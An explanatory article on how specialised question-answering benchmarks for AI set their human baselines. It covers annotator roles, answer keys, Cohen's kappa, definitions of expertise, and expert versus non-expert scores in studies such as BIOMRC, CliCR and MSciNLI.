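# Expert and non-expert annotators in specialised question-answering benchmarks, and the problem of a human performance ceiling

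## Benchmark questions, answer keys and the people behind them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, together with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition that also requires a community of researchers to take up the dataset and metric as a shared way to compare methods. Specialised question-answering benchmarks draw their questions from fields that people study for years, such as medicine, statistics, finance or machine learning. Their makers often publish a human score alongside the AI scores, and claims that a system has passed "expert level" usually rest on comparing the two.

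Some people who work on such a benchmark write the questions, some check them, and some answer them to provide the published human score. Researchers call all of them annotators, a general term for people who add labels, judgements or text to data. Their knowledge affects both the human score and the accuracy of the answer key, which the benchmark maker uses to mark every person and AI system.

### One question, three jobs

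Suppose a benchmark maker hires a doctor to write medical questions, and the doctor writes this one:

> A pregnant woman has had burning pain on passing urine for two days. She has no fever. A urine culture grows *Escherichia coli*, and laboratory tests show that all four drugs below work against it. Which is the most appropriate treatment? (A) cefalexin (B) ciprofloxacin (C) doxycycline (D) nitrofurantoin

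The doctor records A as the correct answer and so acts as the question's author, the person who writes a question and its answer.

Authors tend to work backwards from the answer. The *Item-Writing Guide* (2021), a manual from the US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) for people who write medical examinations, recommends starting with the correct answer and then adding wrong options, or distractors, that are plausible enough to tempt someone who does not know the subject. Ciprofloxacin and doxycycline are the distractors here. Both work against the bacterium, but doctors generally avoid them in pregnancy, so they attract a reader who thinks about the infection and forgets the patient. An author therefore needs to know the field, understand how less informed people go wrong, and write clearly. An author does not need to solve the question, and hardly could, having had the answer before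 writing it.

This makes some faults hard for an author to see. Our doctor was picturing a woman two weeks from delivery but forgot to put that in the question. Doctors avoid nitrofurantoin close to delivery because it can damage the newborn's red blood cells, but they commonly prescribe it in the middle of pregnancy. Because the question doesn't say how far along the woman is, it has two defensible answers.

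A validator checks whether a question is sound and its answer correct. An obstetrician validating this question notices that the stage of pregnancy is missing and adds "at 38 weeks", which makes A the only correct answer. To find the fault, she had to look for circumstances in which a different answer would also be right. Confirming that cefalexin is safe in pregnancy would have been easier, but it would have let the faulty question through. NBME describes the same fault in a sample question about heart defects in children. Candidates must guess the patient's age, the severity of the disease and any earlier treatment, and experts who guess differently reach different answers.

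A validator can read the recorded answer and judge it, or she can answer the question herself before looking. Seeing the recorded answer first may sway her, whereas an answer she reaches alone is separate evidence. NBME recommends a related exercise for question writers, in which they cover the options and try to answer from the case description alone.

The corrected question then goes to a baseline participant, who answers finished questions so that the benchmark maker can report a human score. This might be a family doctor with 200 questions to answer and no access to the recorded answers. The job takes recall, speed and some stamina, but the doctor doesn't have to give reasons. The doctor can rule out ciprofloxacin and doxycycline, guess between the other two options, and be right half the time. People who are good at tests can also use clues that have nothing to do with medicine. NBME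 warns question writers about two such clues, a correct option that is longer than the rest and one that repeats a word from the question.

Skill at writing, checking or answering benchmark questions is weak evidence of skill at the other two. A slow and suspicious pharmacologist might check questions very well but finish only half of the 200 questions when answering them. A quick family doctor might score well but never notice that a question lacks a detail, because experience leads them to assume the most common case. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) make a similar distinction in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, where they list production, evaluation and labelling as the common types of annotation task. Writing a question is production, checking it is evaluation, and picking one of four options is closest to labelling. One person may well do all three for the same benchmark, but a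 reader who knows only that specialists wrote the questions can't tell who checked them or whose answers make up the human score.

### The answer key and accuracy

The answer key is the list of answers that a benchmark counts as correct, which many papers call gold answers or gold labels. Accuracy is the share of questions on which someone's answer matches the key, so matching it on 150 of 200 questions gives an accuracy of 75%. With four options per question, blind guessing yields about 25% on average, which is the baseline for judging scores.

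Matching the key is not quite the same as being right. Harvey and colleagues reserve the term "ground truth" for the true value that an annotation should capture, which may be unknown or contested. Gold labels, which often come from experts, stand in for it. Under the original wording of the antibiotic question, a participant who imagines a woman who is 20 weeks pregnant and chooses nitrofurantoin loses a mark without having made a medical mistake. If the question's author had typed B as the answer by accident, a careless doctor who chose B would gain the mark that every competent doctor lost.

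Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) go further in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, calling the assumption of a single correct answer "a great oversimplification" (NLU is natural language understanding, the branch of AI that deals with the meaning of text). People's answers can differ because someone was careless, because the question leaves something open, or because they bring different knowledge to it. A mismatch with the answer key may therefore come from the participant, the key or the wording, and a percentage score alone does not distinguish between these causes.

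### Agreement, and the correction for chance

A benchmark maker who cannot independently verify an answer key often asks two or more people the same questions and measures their agreement, which is how often they give the same answer. Agreement is easy to compute and doesn't require a key, but for that reason it doesn't show whether the answers are correct.

Two family doctors answer the corrected question about the woman at 38 weeks. Both wrongly choose nitrofurantoin, because they prescribe it for bladder infections most weeks of the year. According to Harvey and colleagues, annotators can agree on a wrong answer because they misinterpret a concept in the same way, share a flawed assumption, or read an ambiguous instruction alike. In measurement theory, reliability is whether a measurement can be repeated and validity is whether it is correct, and agreement between annotators is evidence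 of reliability.

The rate at which two annotators agree puts some limits on their average accuracy. If two annotators answer yes/no questions, each with one right answer, they might agree on 80% of them. On the other 20%, exactly one of them is right, which adds 10 percentage points to their average accuracy. On each question in the 80%, they are either both right or both wrong, so their average accuracy can be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Low agreement therefore rules out high average accuracy, but two annotators can agree often and still get most questions wrong.

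Some agreement also arises by luck. Two people who flip coins over yes/no questions will agree on about half of them. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two people who sort the same items into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when two people always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

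Take two doctors who each answer 100 yes/no questions:

| | Doctor B: yes | Doctor B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: yes | 40 | 10 |
| Doctor A: no | 10 | 40 |

Two doctors give the same answer on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, so observed agreement is 0.8. Each doctor says yes half the time. If their answers were independent, both would say yes on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the questions and both would say no on another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

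Raw agreement of 80% can give very different values of kappa, depending on how much agreement is expected by chance. Suppose two validators judge whether each of 100 questions is sound. Each passes 90 and rejects 10, but they reject no question in common, so they agree only on the 80 that both passed. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. If two people instead choose among four options and each uses all four equally often, chance agreement is only 0.25, and 80% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.73.

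Critics of kappa object to its model of chance, which treats the two people's answers as independent draws at their usual rates. People who are unsure do not really behave like that. Researchers commonly describe values between 0.61 and 0.80 as "substantial" agreement, though that scale was proposed without evidence for its cut-offs. A plainer limitation for benchmarks is that the formula does not use the answer key. If the two doctors in the table each score 90%, and the benchmark maker then discovers that every entry in the key is backwards and reverses them all, both doctors' scores drop to 10% but their kappa is still 0.6.

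### Who answers, and with what help

Three kinds of people commonly answer benchmark questions. One is the crowd worker, whom the benchmark maker recruits through an online task platform, usually without testing their knowledge of the field. Screening tends to be based on workers' record on the platform and their location. For one reading-comprehension dataset that Declerck and colleagues describe, workers had to be in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom, with at least 50 earlier tasks on the platform and a 95% acceptance rate for their work.

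A matched expert is a person trained in the field of the question, such as an obstetrician for the question about the woman at 38 weeks. An adjacent specialist, such as a cardiologist or a biochemist with a doctorate, has advanced training in a different field. The labels depend on the question, so for one about heart rhythm, the cardiologist would be the matched expert and the obstetrician would be the adjacent specialist.

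Test conditions matter as well as who takes the test. In a closed-book test participants answer without reference material, and in an open-book test they may consult it or search the web. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022) compares the two settings to closed-book and open-book student exams. In a closed-book test, an AI system has to rely on what it stored during training. The family doctor would have to remember a warning about nitrofurantoin, which would take a minute to find in a drug handbook if the test were open-book. A crowd worker with the same handbook might also find the warning, or might not know to look for it.

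Some researchers also use "open-book" for questions that come with a passage to read, as *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) does. This is a different task for a person, who has to find the answer in the given text but does not have to decide where to look.

A human baseline is a score measured on particular people under stated conditions, such as 72% for ten family doctors working closed-book with two minutes a question. A human ceiling is the highest score that people, on some stated definition, could reach on the benchmark. Researchers have to construct a ceiling, perhaps from the best individual's score or from a panel in which each question goes to a matched expert. The choice is harder when a benchmark mixes fields, because no one person is an expert in all of them. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *HumanVQA*,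 where they recommend a fixed procedure for testing people on questions about images. They call the resulting score "a standardized reference, not a human ceiling", since it does not cover people who are free to zoom in or take unlimited time.

### Why benchmark makers report a human score

One reason to report a human score is to show that the task can be done. If every AI system scores 20%, the questions may be hard, or they may be impossible to answer from the information in them. A person who answers them correctly rules out the second possibility, and for this purpose it hardly matters how typical the person was or how much time they had. Kang and colleagues note that some published human scores for image benchmarks were collected only for this purpose.

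Human answers also help to check the key. In an examination example from NBME, the key listed option B, but only 2% of candidates chose it, while 76% of all candidates and 91% of the top quarter chose C. NBME concludes that the key is almost certainly wrong but still wants a content expert to confirm it. A benchmark with three participants per question provides much weaker evidence than an examination with many candidates. If the participants lack training in the field, a popular answer that contradicts the key may also simply be a common mistake, as with the two family doctors and nitrofurantoin.

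Human scores attract most attention as a reference point for AI scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, issued by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It gives the example of a 10% score, which readers cannot judge as strong or poor without a baseline. Reuel and colleagues want benchmark makers to report both the human score and the score that random answers would get.

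Who the participants were matters a great deal for this purpose. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with human cognitive abilities, recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the systems. It proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a comparison with people in general. On the antibiotic question, though, such a sample would mostly show how many adults have learned about nitrofurantoin. Any claim about obstetricians should be based on obstetricians' scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, requires developers who publish a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how much time they had.

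## What makes an annotator an expert

Benchmark makers who publish a human score often describe the people who produced it as experts, which can mean any of four things. The person may hold a credential, such as a medical licence or a doctorate. They may have trained in the question's field. They may have answered many similar questions, most of them correctly. Or they may know the task format, meaning what kind of answer the benchmark maker expects and how it will be marked.

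Many people have all four. A dermatologist who writes questions for a medical board has a licence, knows skin disease, has passed examinations on it and is familiar with multiple-choice questions. Caley, O'Leary and colleagues (2013), in *What is an expert?*, treat expertise as a system of interacting factors, using taxonomists, the biologists who classify species, as their example. But a person can easily have only one or two of the four.

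### Hard cases

Suppose a cardiologist with twenty years of practice gets a question about a patient whose itchy, ring-shaped rash has spread after two weeks of steroid cream. The answer is a fungal infection, which steroid creams can make worse. The cardiologist may last have studied skin disease for a few weeks as a student, while a second-year dermatology trainee sees rashes like this all the time. On this question, the trainee is the matched expert and the cardiologist is an adjacent specialist. A benchmark maker who recruits "physicians" would put them in the same group, and one who ranks physicians by years of experience would put the cardiologist first.

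Training in the right field does not guarantee a high score either. *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduced StatQA, a benchmark that describes a table of data and asks a question about it. Participants must pick the relevant columns and every statistical method that applies, and they score only if both choices match the answer key exactly. One worked example asks whether there is a linear correlation between television advertising budgets and sales revenue. The key lists the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients. A student who has just learned that all three come under "correlation" would tick them all and get the mark. A working statistician might tick only Pearson and score nothing, though that answer is defensible because the other two measure whether two quantities tend to rise together, whether or not the relationship is a straight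 line.

Annotators can lose marks because of the answer format even when nobody disputes the correct answer. A physician who has taken only oral examinations may know how to treat a patient but struggle to choose the "most appropriate" of five written options when two are reasonable. Dhingra, Mazaitis and Cohen (2017), in *QUASAR*, tested people on trivia questions and report that their scoring penalised people who typed "0" where the key had "zero". A few practice questions would probably prevent most errors of this kind, which otherwise look like a lack of knowledge.

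Researchers who study expert judgement draw similar distinctions. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) distinguish three kinds of expertise. Substantive expertise is deep knowledge of a field, adaptive expertise is the ability to apply that knowledge in new circumstances, and normative expertise is the ability to express what one knows, and how sure one is, in numbers and probabilities. A marine biologist may know a reef well but still be poor at estimating how much of its coral will bleach next year.

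### Who gets the label in published studies

For StatQA, Zhu and colleagues recruited six postgraduate students and grouped them by degree subject, with three in statistics and three in other scientific or technical subjects. All six watched a tutorial video on the testing platform, which should have reduced the format problem for both groups. Because the second group had studied related subjects, the comparison measures what a statistics degree adds to a scientific education. A comparison with the general public might well give a larger gap. Two postgraduates in statistics also checked the benchmark's questions, which Zhu and colleagues call "expert reviews", so "expert" here includes people still studying the subject.

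*FinanceMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 1,200 finance problems that require calculation, relied on a professional credential. Its two experts both held the CFA (Chartered Financial Analyst) licence for investment professionals. Candidates must pass a series of finance examinations, so the licence, unlike a job title, is some evidence of accuracy on finance questions. The main text does not give the background of the two non-experts. They might be economics students or people who have never read a balance sheet, and the gap between experts and non-experts could depend heavily on that background.

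Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *CliCR*, had one expert and one novice fill gaps in sentences drawn from clinical case reports. Both readers had a background in linguistics, but only the expert had one in medicine. This pairing is sensible because it leaves medicine as the main known difference between them. But with only one reader of each kind, we cannot separate the effect of medical training from other differences between the two people, such as patience with a long report. The reports also come from many medical specialties, so even the expert probably read many of them as a specialist in an adjacent field.

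For the trivia questions in QUASAR, Dhingra and colleagues chose "an avid trivia enthusiast" as their domain expert, and for a second set of questions, about software, they chose a developer with several years of programming experience. Trivia has no licence or degree course, so the natural substitute would be a record of accuracy, such as results in a quiz league; enthusiasm is weaker evidence of expertise. The experts also worked closed-book, while the non-experts could search a collection of documents, so any difference in their scores combines the effects of background and search access.

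*Beyond Accuracy* (Roy, Khatua and colleagues, 2024) shows most clearly that a person can be an expert in one of the four senses but not in another. The study recruited 44 "medical experts" through Prolific, an online platform for paid research tasks, to find the faults in explanations GPT-4 had given for wrong answers to questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Participants needed fluent English and a graduate degree in biomedical science, medicine or health, so a laboratory biochemist could qualify as well as a surgeon.

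Roy and colleagues then asked the participants about their backgrounds. By the percentages they report, 33 of the 44 had worked in a clinical setting, 27 already knew the format of the examination, and 24 had taken or passed it. At least nine people with clinical experience had therefore not taken the examination, and 11 participants had no clinical experience. The participants held 17 nationalities, and Roy and colleagues point out that training and guidelines differ between countries. The paper uses "medical experts" for all 44, but nearly half had not taken the examination, so the term does not mean practising doctors who had passed it.

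### Does status predict accuracy?

Most of these choices assume that better-credentialed people give better answers. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this on 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology. The specialists attended six workshops of 13 to 25 people in Australia and New Zealand. They first introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute each. Each person then privately rated everyone in their workshop, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they expected that person to answer test questions on the workshop's topic. A person's status was the average rating they received from the others.

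The participants next answered five to ten factual questions, giving a best guess and a range for quantities that the organisers could check, for example against experimental results not yet published. They discussed the answers, then answered again in private. Burgman and colleagues measured how far each person's best guesses fell from the true values, using a logarithmic scale so that one wild guess would not dominate the average.

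The participants largely agreed on who the experts were. Status correlated with years of experience in all six workshops (0.49 to 0.84), and people's ratings of themselves matched their colleagues' ratings even more closely. But status was not significantly correlated with error in any workshop, either before discussion (−0.39 to 0.22) or after it (−0.47 to 0.12), where negative values mean that higher-status people were closer to the truth. Burgman and colleagues concluded that status cannot identify the most accurate people and that only a test can.

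Their results are more compatible with an effect of status than that conclusion suggests. Nine of the twelve correlations are negative, and the average is about −0.2 in each round. The groups were also small. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to count as significant, and in one workshop of 20 it was −0.441. Five to ten questions give only a rough measure of each person's accuracy, which makes any real relationship look weaker than it is. Status probably helps a little, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in accuracy, so status is a poor way to choose between two specialists.

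The result concerns differences among people who already had some relevant training. Burgman and colleagues accept that specialists generally do better than laypeople within their own field, so a benchmark maker can still expect dermatologists to do better than crowd workers on questions about rashes. The workshop participants also had to estimate quantities, whereas the answers to many benchmark questions are in textbooks, and training may well matter more for those questions.

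Later studies of judgement mostly agree, although Burgman co-wrote two of them. Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as sea temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. They found no clear difference in accuracy by title, age or affiliation, though people who had published on the subject gave ranges that better reflected their uncertainty. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, asked 25 people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, whether 25 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the study. Few facts about participants' careers were related to their accuracy, but those who had taken more courses in statistics or quantitative methods were more accurate. In *Predicting the replicability of social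 and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, groups of beginners classified 69% of claims correctly and experienced groups 61%, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

Experience seems to matter in some jobs. *The Scientific Basis and Advantage of Human Experiential Assessment* studied people who grade a medicinal fruit by its look and feel. Those with longer careers made more accurate judgements, while education made no detectable difference. However, the accompanying figure labels the measure "reproducibility", so the experienced graders may have been more consistent without being more correct.

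Burgman and colleagues attribute such differences between fields to feedback. People learn from experience when feedback is quick, clear and personal, as it is for a weather forecaster who sees the next day whether it rained. An emergency physician who sends a patient home, however, may never find out whether the diagnosis was right. Twenty years in a job with little feedback could leave a person more confident but no more accurate.

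### Choosing people by a qualifying test

A benchmark maker could instead give every applicant a short test and accept those who pass. This measures accuracy directly, and it lets in capable people who have no credential, such as a self-taught programmer. Researchers who collect expert estimates for risk assessments already do something similar. Using a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, they ask experts some questions whose answers are already known to the researchers, and give more weight to the experts who do well. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) describes a study of this kind for the World Health Organization, with 72 experts on foodborne disease.

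Wintle and colleagues provide some evidence on how well a test predicts later accuracy. Before the main task, their participants took a 22-question quiz on statistics and on research about research. People with higher scores made smaller errors, but the correlation was statistically significant only after group discussion (−0.46, compared with −0.34 before it). The effect was modest, with five more correct answers corresponding to an improvement in accuracy of about a quarter of the gap between the best and worst participants. Questions on statistical concepts predicted accuracy better than those on published facts, perhaps because people can apply statistical reasoning to any study. With only 25 participants, that difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that a qualifying test should assess reasoning as well as recall.

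A short test also misclassifies some applicants. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, an applicant who would get 70% of all such questions right passes about 24% of the time, and one who would get 85% right fails about 17% of the time. Wintle and colleagues used 25 questions in their main task partly because earlier analyses had shown that accuracy scores were unstable with fewer than 20 questions.

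The main objection to a qualifying test is that, if the same people wrote the test and the benchmark, it may select annotators who agree with them even where they are wrong. On the advertising question, the statistician who ticks only Pearson fails, while the student who ticks all three passes. This inflates the human score. It does more harm when the test is used to hire validators, because it turns away people who would have challenged the answer key.

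Luck also inflates the published score if the benchmark maker counts the qualifying questions in it. If a large group of applicants would each get 70% right in the long run, those who score at least 16 out of 20 will average about 83% on the test by luck alone. On new questions they would average about 70%.

Questions from an independent source avoid most of this. A benchmark maker could use past papers from a professional examination, although specialists wrote those too and may share the same mistakes. *The Alternative Factors Leading to Replication Crisis* makes the more radical proposal of measuring expertise by predictions that anyone can later check, so that the measure does not depend on other experts' opinions. For example, a dermatologist could predict what a biopsy will show. This works less well for a question about the most appropriate treatment, where the recorded answer may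 be a professional consensus.

Whether to select annotators by test also depends on what the benchmark maker wants to claim about human performance. People who pass a demanding test are not typical of their profession, so their average score is a poor estimate of how the profession as a whole would do. Estimating that for dermatologists, for example, requires a sample of ordinary practitioners, including weak ones. A tested group is more useful for estimating a human ceiling.

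### What an "expert" score needs to come with

To interpret a human score, readers need to know what kind of expertise the annotators had and how strictly they were selected. If they learn only that two physicians scored 80%, the physicians might be cardiologists answering questions about skin, or they might have qualified by doing well on the same questions. A benchmark maker could instead report that eight practising dermatologists applied, that five passed a 25-question test taken from an old board examination, and that these five answered 60 new dermatology questions closed-book after ten for practice.

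If the benchmark covers several fields, the benchmark maker also has to state who answered which questions. Five doctors from five specialties may all be experts, but if each of them answers every question, most of the answers come from specialists in adjacent fields. The benchmark maker has to describe the comparison group in the same detail, because a 15-point "expert advantage" over medical students means something different from the same advantage over crowd workers. Roy and colleagues call detailed reporting on annotators essential for judging the annotators' work and note that most recent studies leave it out, though the four background questions they used themselves would take a participant about a minute to answer.

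## Questions whose answer is in a supplied text: medicine and research papers

Many specialised benchmarks give participants a passage with each question, such as a patient's case report or the abstract of a research paper, and ask them to answer from it. Everyone reads the same passage, so an expert's advantage can be small. In three studies of such tasks, experts scored 3 to 10 points higher than non-experts. Other benchmarks, such as StatQA with its tables and FinQA with its company reports, supply material but not the method for using it.

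### Reading skill and field knowledge

Answering from a passage takes reading skill, which means finding the relevant sentences, keeping track of what each phrase refers to and noticing negations. It may also take prior knowledge of the subject. A lawyer who reads well but knows no medicine can still answer some medical questions. One gap-filling question in CliCR, Šuster and Daelemans's set of clinical case reports, is about what doctors should avoid when they taper a patient's steroids. The report describes "tapering of corticosteroids" with "no clinical relapse", and the answer is "relapse". The lawyer can find it by looking for the word "tapering".

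Field knowledge matters more when the question and the passage use different words. If the report mentions dyspnoea and the question asks about shortness of breath, a reader without medical training has to know or guess that the terms mean the same thing. Field knowledge also matters more when the passage omits a step. A report might describe a patient on warfarin who started an antibiotic and had a severe nosebleed a week later. A doctor knows that some antibiotics strengthen warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and so connects the antibiotic to the nosebleed. Šuster and Daelemans call this a bridging inference, an inference that relies on background knowledge of the field.

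They explain the expert's advantage with an idea from the psychologists Walter Kintsch and Katherine Rawson. To understand a text, people build a "situation model", a mental picture of the events it describes. Experts do this almost automatically in their own field, while novices have to work out how the people, drugs and diseases relate to one another. If that is right, a novice with plenty of time could close some of the gap, and a tight time limit would widen it.

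People also differ in how carefully they read. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and AI systems at deciding whether "they" in a text means one person or several. Crowd workers who called themselves experts in English scored 68.5%, compared with 69.0% for those who did not. Local students, for whom English was a second language, scored 80.8%. The paper's explanation is that the recruitment platform probably did not make clear that "expertise" meant linguistics, though the students may also have paid more attention. A benchmark maker who compares motivated doctors with bored crowd workers could easily mistake a difference in attention for a difference in medical knowledge.

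### Hiding the vocabulary

Stavropoulos, Pappas and colleagues (2020), in *BIOMRC*, tested people who knew biomedical vocabulary and people who didn't. Each question is the title of a biomedical paper with one term removed, usually the name of a disease or something similar. Participants read the abstract and choose the missing term from an average of six or seven that appear in it. The researchers generated more than 800,000 questions automatically and had people answer 60 of them.

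Two biomedical experts and three graduate students in computer science each answered all 60 questions. For 30 questions (Setting A), they could see the names of the biomedical terms. For the other 30 (Setting B), a numbered code replaced each name, so a participant might learn that entity 2 was more common in patients with entity 5 without learning what either was.

With the names visible, the experts averaged 85.0% and the students 81.7%, a difference of one question in 30. One question had the title "Cardio-vascular system condition in", followed by a gap. The abstract described heart tests on 53 patients with a lung infection, respiratory mycoplasmosis. Both experts chose the infection. Two of the three students chose a heart muscle disease, perhaps because it matched "cardio-vascular", although the abstract reported no sign of it in these patients.

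With the names hidden, the experts averaged 61.7% and the students 55.6%. Hiding the names widened the gap from about 3 points to 6, when it should have narrowed it if the experts' advantage came mainly from knowing the terms. Stavropoulos and colleagues suggest that experts are better at inferring a hidden term from the surrounding sentences.

The experts may have outscored the students in Setting B partly because they were more willing to guess. Participants could skip a question if they had no idea, and a skipped question counted as wrong. The students skipped four questions each on average, while the two experts skipped one between them. On the questions they answered, the students were right about 64% of the time and the experts about 63%, so the whole gap comes from skipped questions. This doesn't make the students as good as the experts, because they probably skipped the harder questions.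 Random guesses on the skipped questions would have raised the students' average by about 2 points.

The fall of more than 20 points from Setting A to Setting B is also hard to interpret, because the two settings used different questions. Stavropoulos and colleagues ran four AI models on these small sets and on a larger set of 6,250 questions. On the larger set, the models did about as well with hidden names as with visible ones. On the 30 questions in Setting B, all four scored 12 to 20 points below their results on the larger set, so those questions were probably harder than most, and hiding the names may account for only part of the fall in human scores. The best of the four models, now long out of date, scored 90% in Setting A, above the experts, but 80% on the larger set.

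The experts and students differed more clearly in agreement than in accuracy. With names visible, Cohen's kappa was 0.70 for the two experts and averaged 0.66 across pairs of students. With names hidden, it was 0.72 for the experts and 0.47 for the students. Stavropoulos and colleagues think the students had trouble following the text once they had to rely on it alone, while the experts could no longer draw on differing prior knowledge.

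On at least three questions in Setting B, both experts chose the same answer and it differed from the key. Observed agreement cannot be lower than kappa, so they gave the same answer to at least 21 questions. They had 37 correct answers between them, so both can have been right on at most 18. They may have made the same mistakes, but the key is only the name that appeared in the original title, and with the names hidden, another candidate might fit the gap just as well.

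### Inferences that are not in the text

The expert and the novice in CliCR answered the same 100 questions. The reports averaged nearly 1,500 words, and each question took about 15 minutes, so each person spent about 25 hours on the task. Under exact match, one of the two scoring methods Šuster and Daelemans used, the expert got 35% and the novice 31%. Exact match requires the same words as the key, apart from details such as articles and punctuation.

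The other measure, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the participant's words that are in the key's answer, with recall, the share of the key's words that the participant used:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the answer key has "chest CT" and a participant writes "CT scan of the chest", then, ignoring "the", precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2 and F1 is 0.67. The expert's average F1 was 53.7% and the novice's 45.1%, a difference of 8.6 points, though the paper's text gives the gap as 7. Both scores are low partly because about 16% of the questions could not be answered from the report and many others had more than one reasonable answer.

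Šuster and Daelemans attribute most of the expert's lead to questions that needed a bridging inference, on which the expert was 10 points ahead. The scores are only weak evidence for this, because the expert seems to have done better on the other questions too. The expert's overall lead was 8.6 points, so if half of the questions needed a bridging inference, the lead on the rest would be about 7 points.

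Sadat and Caragea (2024) found a slightly larger gap on a related task. In *MSCINLI*, they gave people two sentences from a computer science paper and asked how the sentences were related. This is sentence-pair inference rather than question answering, but everyone still reads the same text. The second sentence may restate or specify the first, contrast with it, or be unrelated to it, or one sentence may give the reason for the other. In one pair, the first sentence describes "inter-cell thermal interference" in a type of computer memory, and the second describes heat from one memory cell disturbing its neighbours. The second restates the first, and someone who knows what "thermal" means could see that without knowing how the memory works. Other pairs are harder because people don't see the surrounding paragraph, which might have explained the terms.

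Sadat and Caragea hired three experts with relevant backgrounds and three non-experts with no background in any of the benchmark's five fields. All six first practised on pilot questions. The experts averaged 89.3% and the non-experts 79.8% on macro F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the four relations. Their average accuracies were 89.1% and 79.5%, and random guessing would give 25%.

The standard deviation on macro F1 was 1.2 points among the experts and 4.4 among the non-experts. In a group of three, no score can be more than about 1.4 standard deviations from the average. The best non-expert therefore scored at most about 86% and the worst expert at least 87%, so every expert beat every non-expert. If background made no difference, that ordering would happen by luck one time in 20. This is better evidence of an expert advantage than BIOMRC or CliCR provides, though the six people answered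 only a "small" random sample of the test questions, and Sadat and Caragea don't give its size.

The way the test set was filtered probably raised both groups' scores. Each pair of sentences was originally joined by a phrase such as "therefore" or "however". Three trained computer science students labelled the relation between the sentences after the phrase was deleted. Pairs were kept only if the majority label matched the deleted phrase. This removed 12% of the pairs, presumably including many of the unclear ones.

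Sadat and Caragea do not report separate human scores for the five fields, which were hardware, networks, software engineering, security and machine learning. The only human figures by field are for how often the students' majority label matched the deleted phrase, from 84.6% for hardware to 90.5% for networks. These figures describe how the answer key was made and are weak evidence of who would do well on the finished questions. A security specialist answering a hardware question is working in a neighbouring field, so the experts' average may be lower than it would have been if each had answered questions in their own field.

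In a follow-up, *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference*, Shaik, Sadat and colleagues (2025) came closer to a matched-expert design by hiring separate annotators with relevant backgrounds for psychology, engineering and public health. However, these annotators only helped to make the answer key, and the paper doesn't compare them with non-experts.

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) uses the human scores from 2024 to argue that AI systems are well behind people at inference across specialised fields. But it compares the non-experts with RoBERTa, a system from 2019, so the comparison does not measure what current systems can do.

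### Thirteen readers

Together, the three studies compared six experts with seven non-experts:

| Benchmark | Experts | Non-experts | Questions | Expert average | Non-expert average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOMRC, names visible | 2 | 3 | 30 | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| BIOMRC, names hidden | 2 | 3 | 30 | 61.7% | 55.6% |
| CliCR | 1 | 1 | 100 | 53.7% (F1) | 45.1% (F1) |
| MSciNLI | 3 | 3 | not stated | 89.3% (macro F1) | 79.8% (macro F1) |

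The experts did better every time, so a real advantage is likely, but its size is very uncertain. Even if every BIOMRC answer is treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 6 points with names visible and 8 with names hidden, which is larger than the gaps themselves. Adding questions would only partly reduce this uncertainty, because CliCR's 100 questions already give a fair estimate of one expert's performance, but a different expert might have scored 10 points higher or lower.

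Who the non-experts were also matters. The students who took BIOMRC presumably read research papers regularly, even if not biomedical ones, and they came closest to the experts. MSciNLI's non-experts came from a crowdsourcing platform, and Sadat and Caragea do not describe their education. The wider gap between them and the experts could reflect less practice with scientific prose as well as less knowledge of computer science.

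### With and without the conclusion

The difficulty of a question also depends on how directly the passage answers it. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built the *PubMedQA* benchmark from medical papers whose titles are questions, such as whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) afterwards. Participants answer yes, no or maybe from the abstract. The abstracts normally end with a conclusion that gives the answer, so Jin and colleagues removed it from the version given to AI systems.

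Two people training to be doctors labelled 1,000 of these questions. One saw the whole abstract, and the other saw it without the conclusion. On the 500 questions in the test set, the first matched the final key 90.4% of the time and the second 78.0%. Always answering "yes" would score 55.2%. The 12-point difference between the two people is larger than any of the overall gaps between experts and non-experts in the table. Having the conclusion probably explains much of it, but part of it could come from other differences between them.

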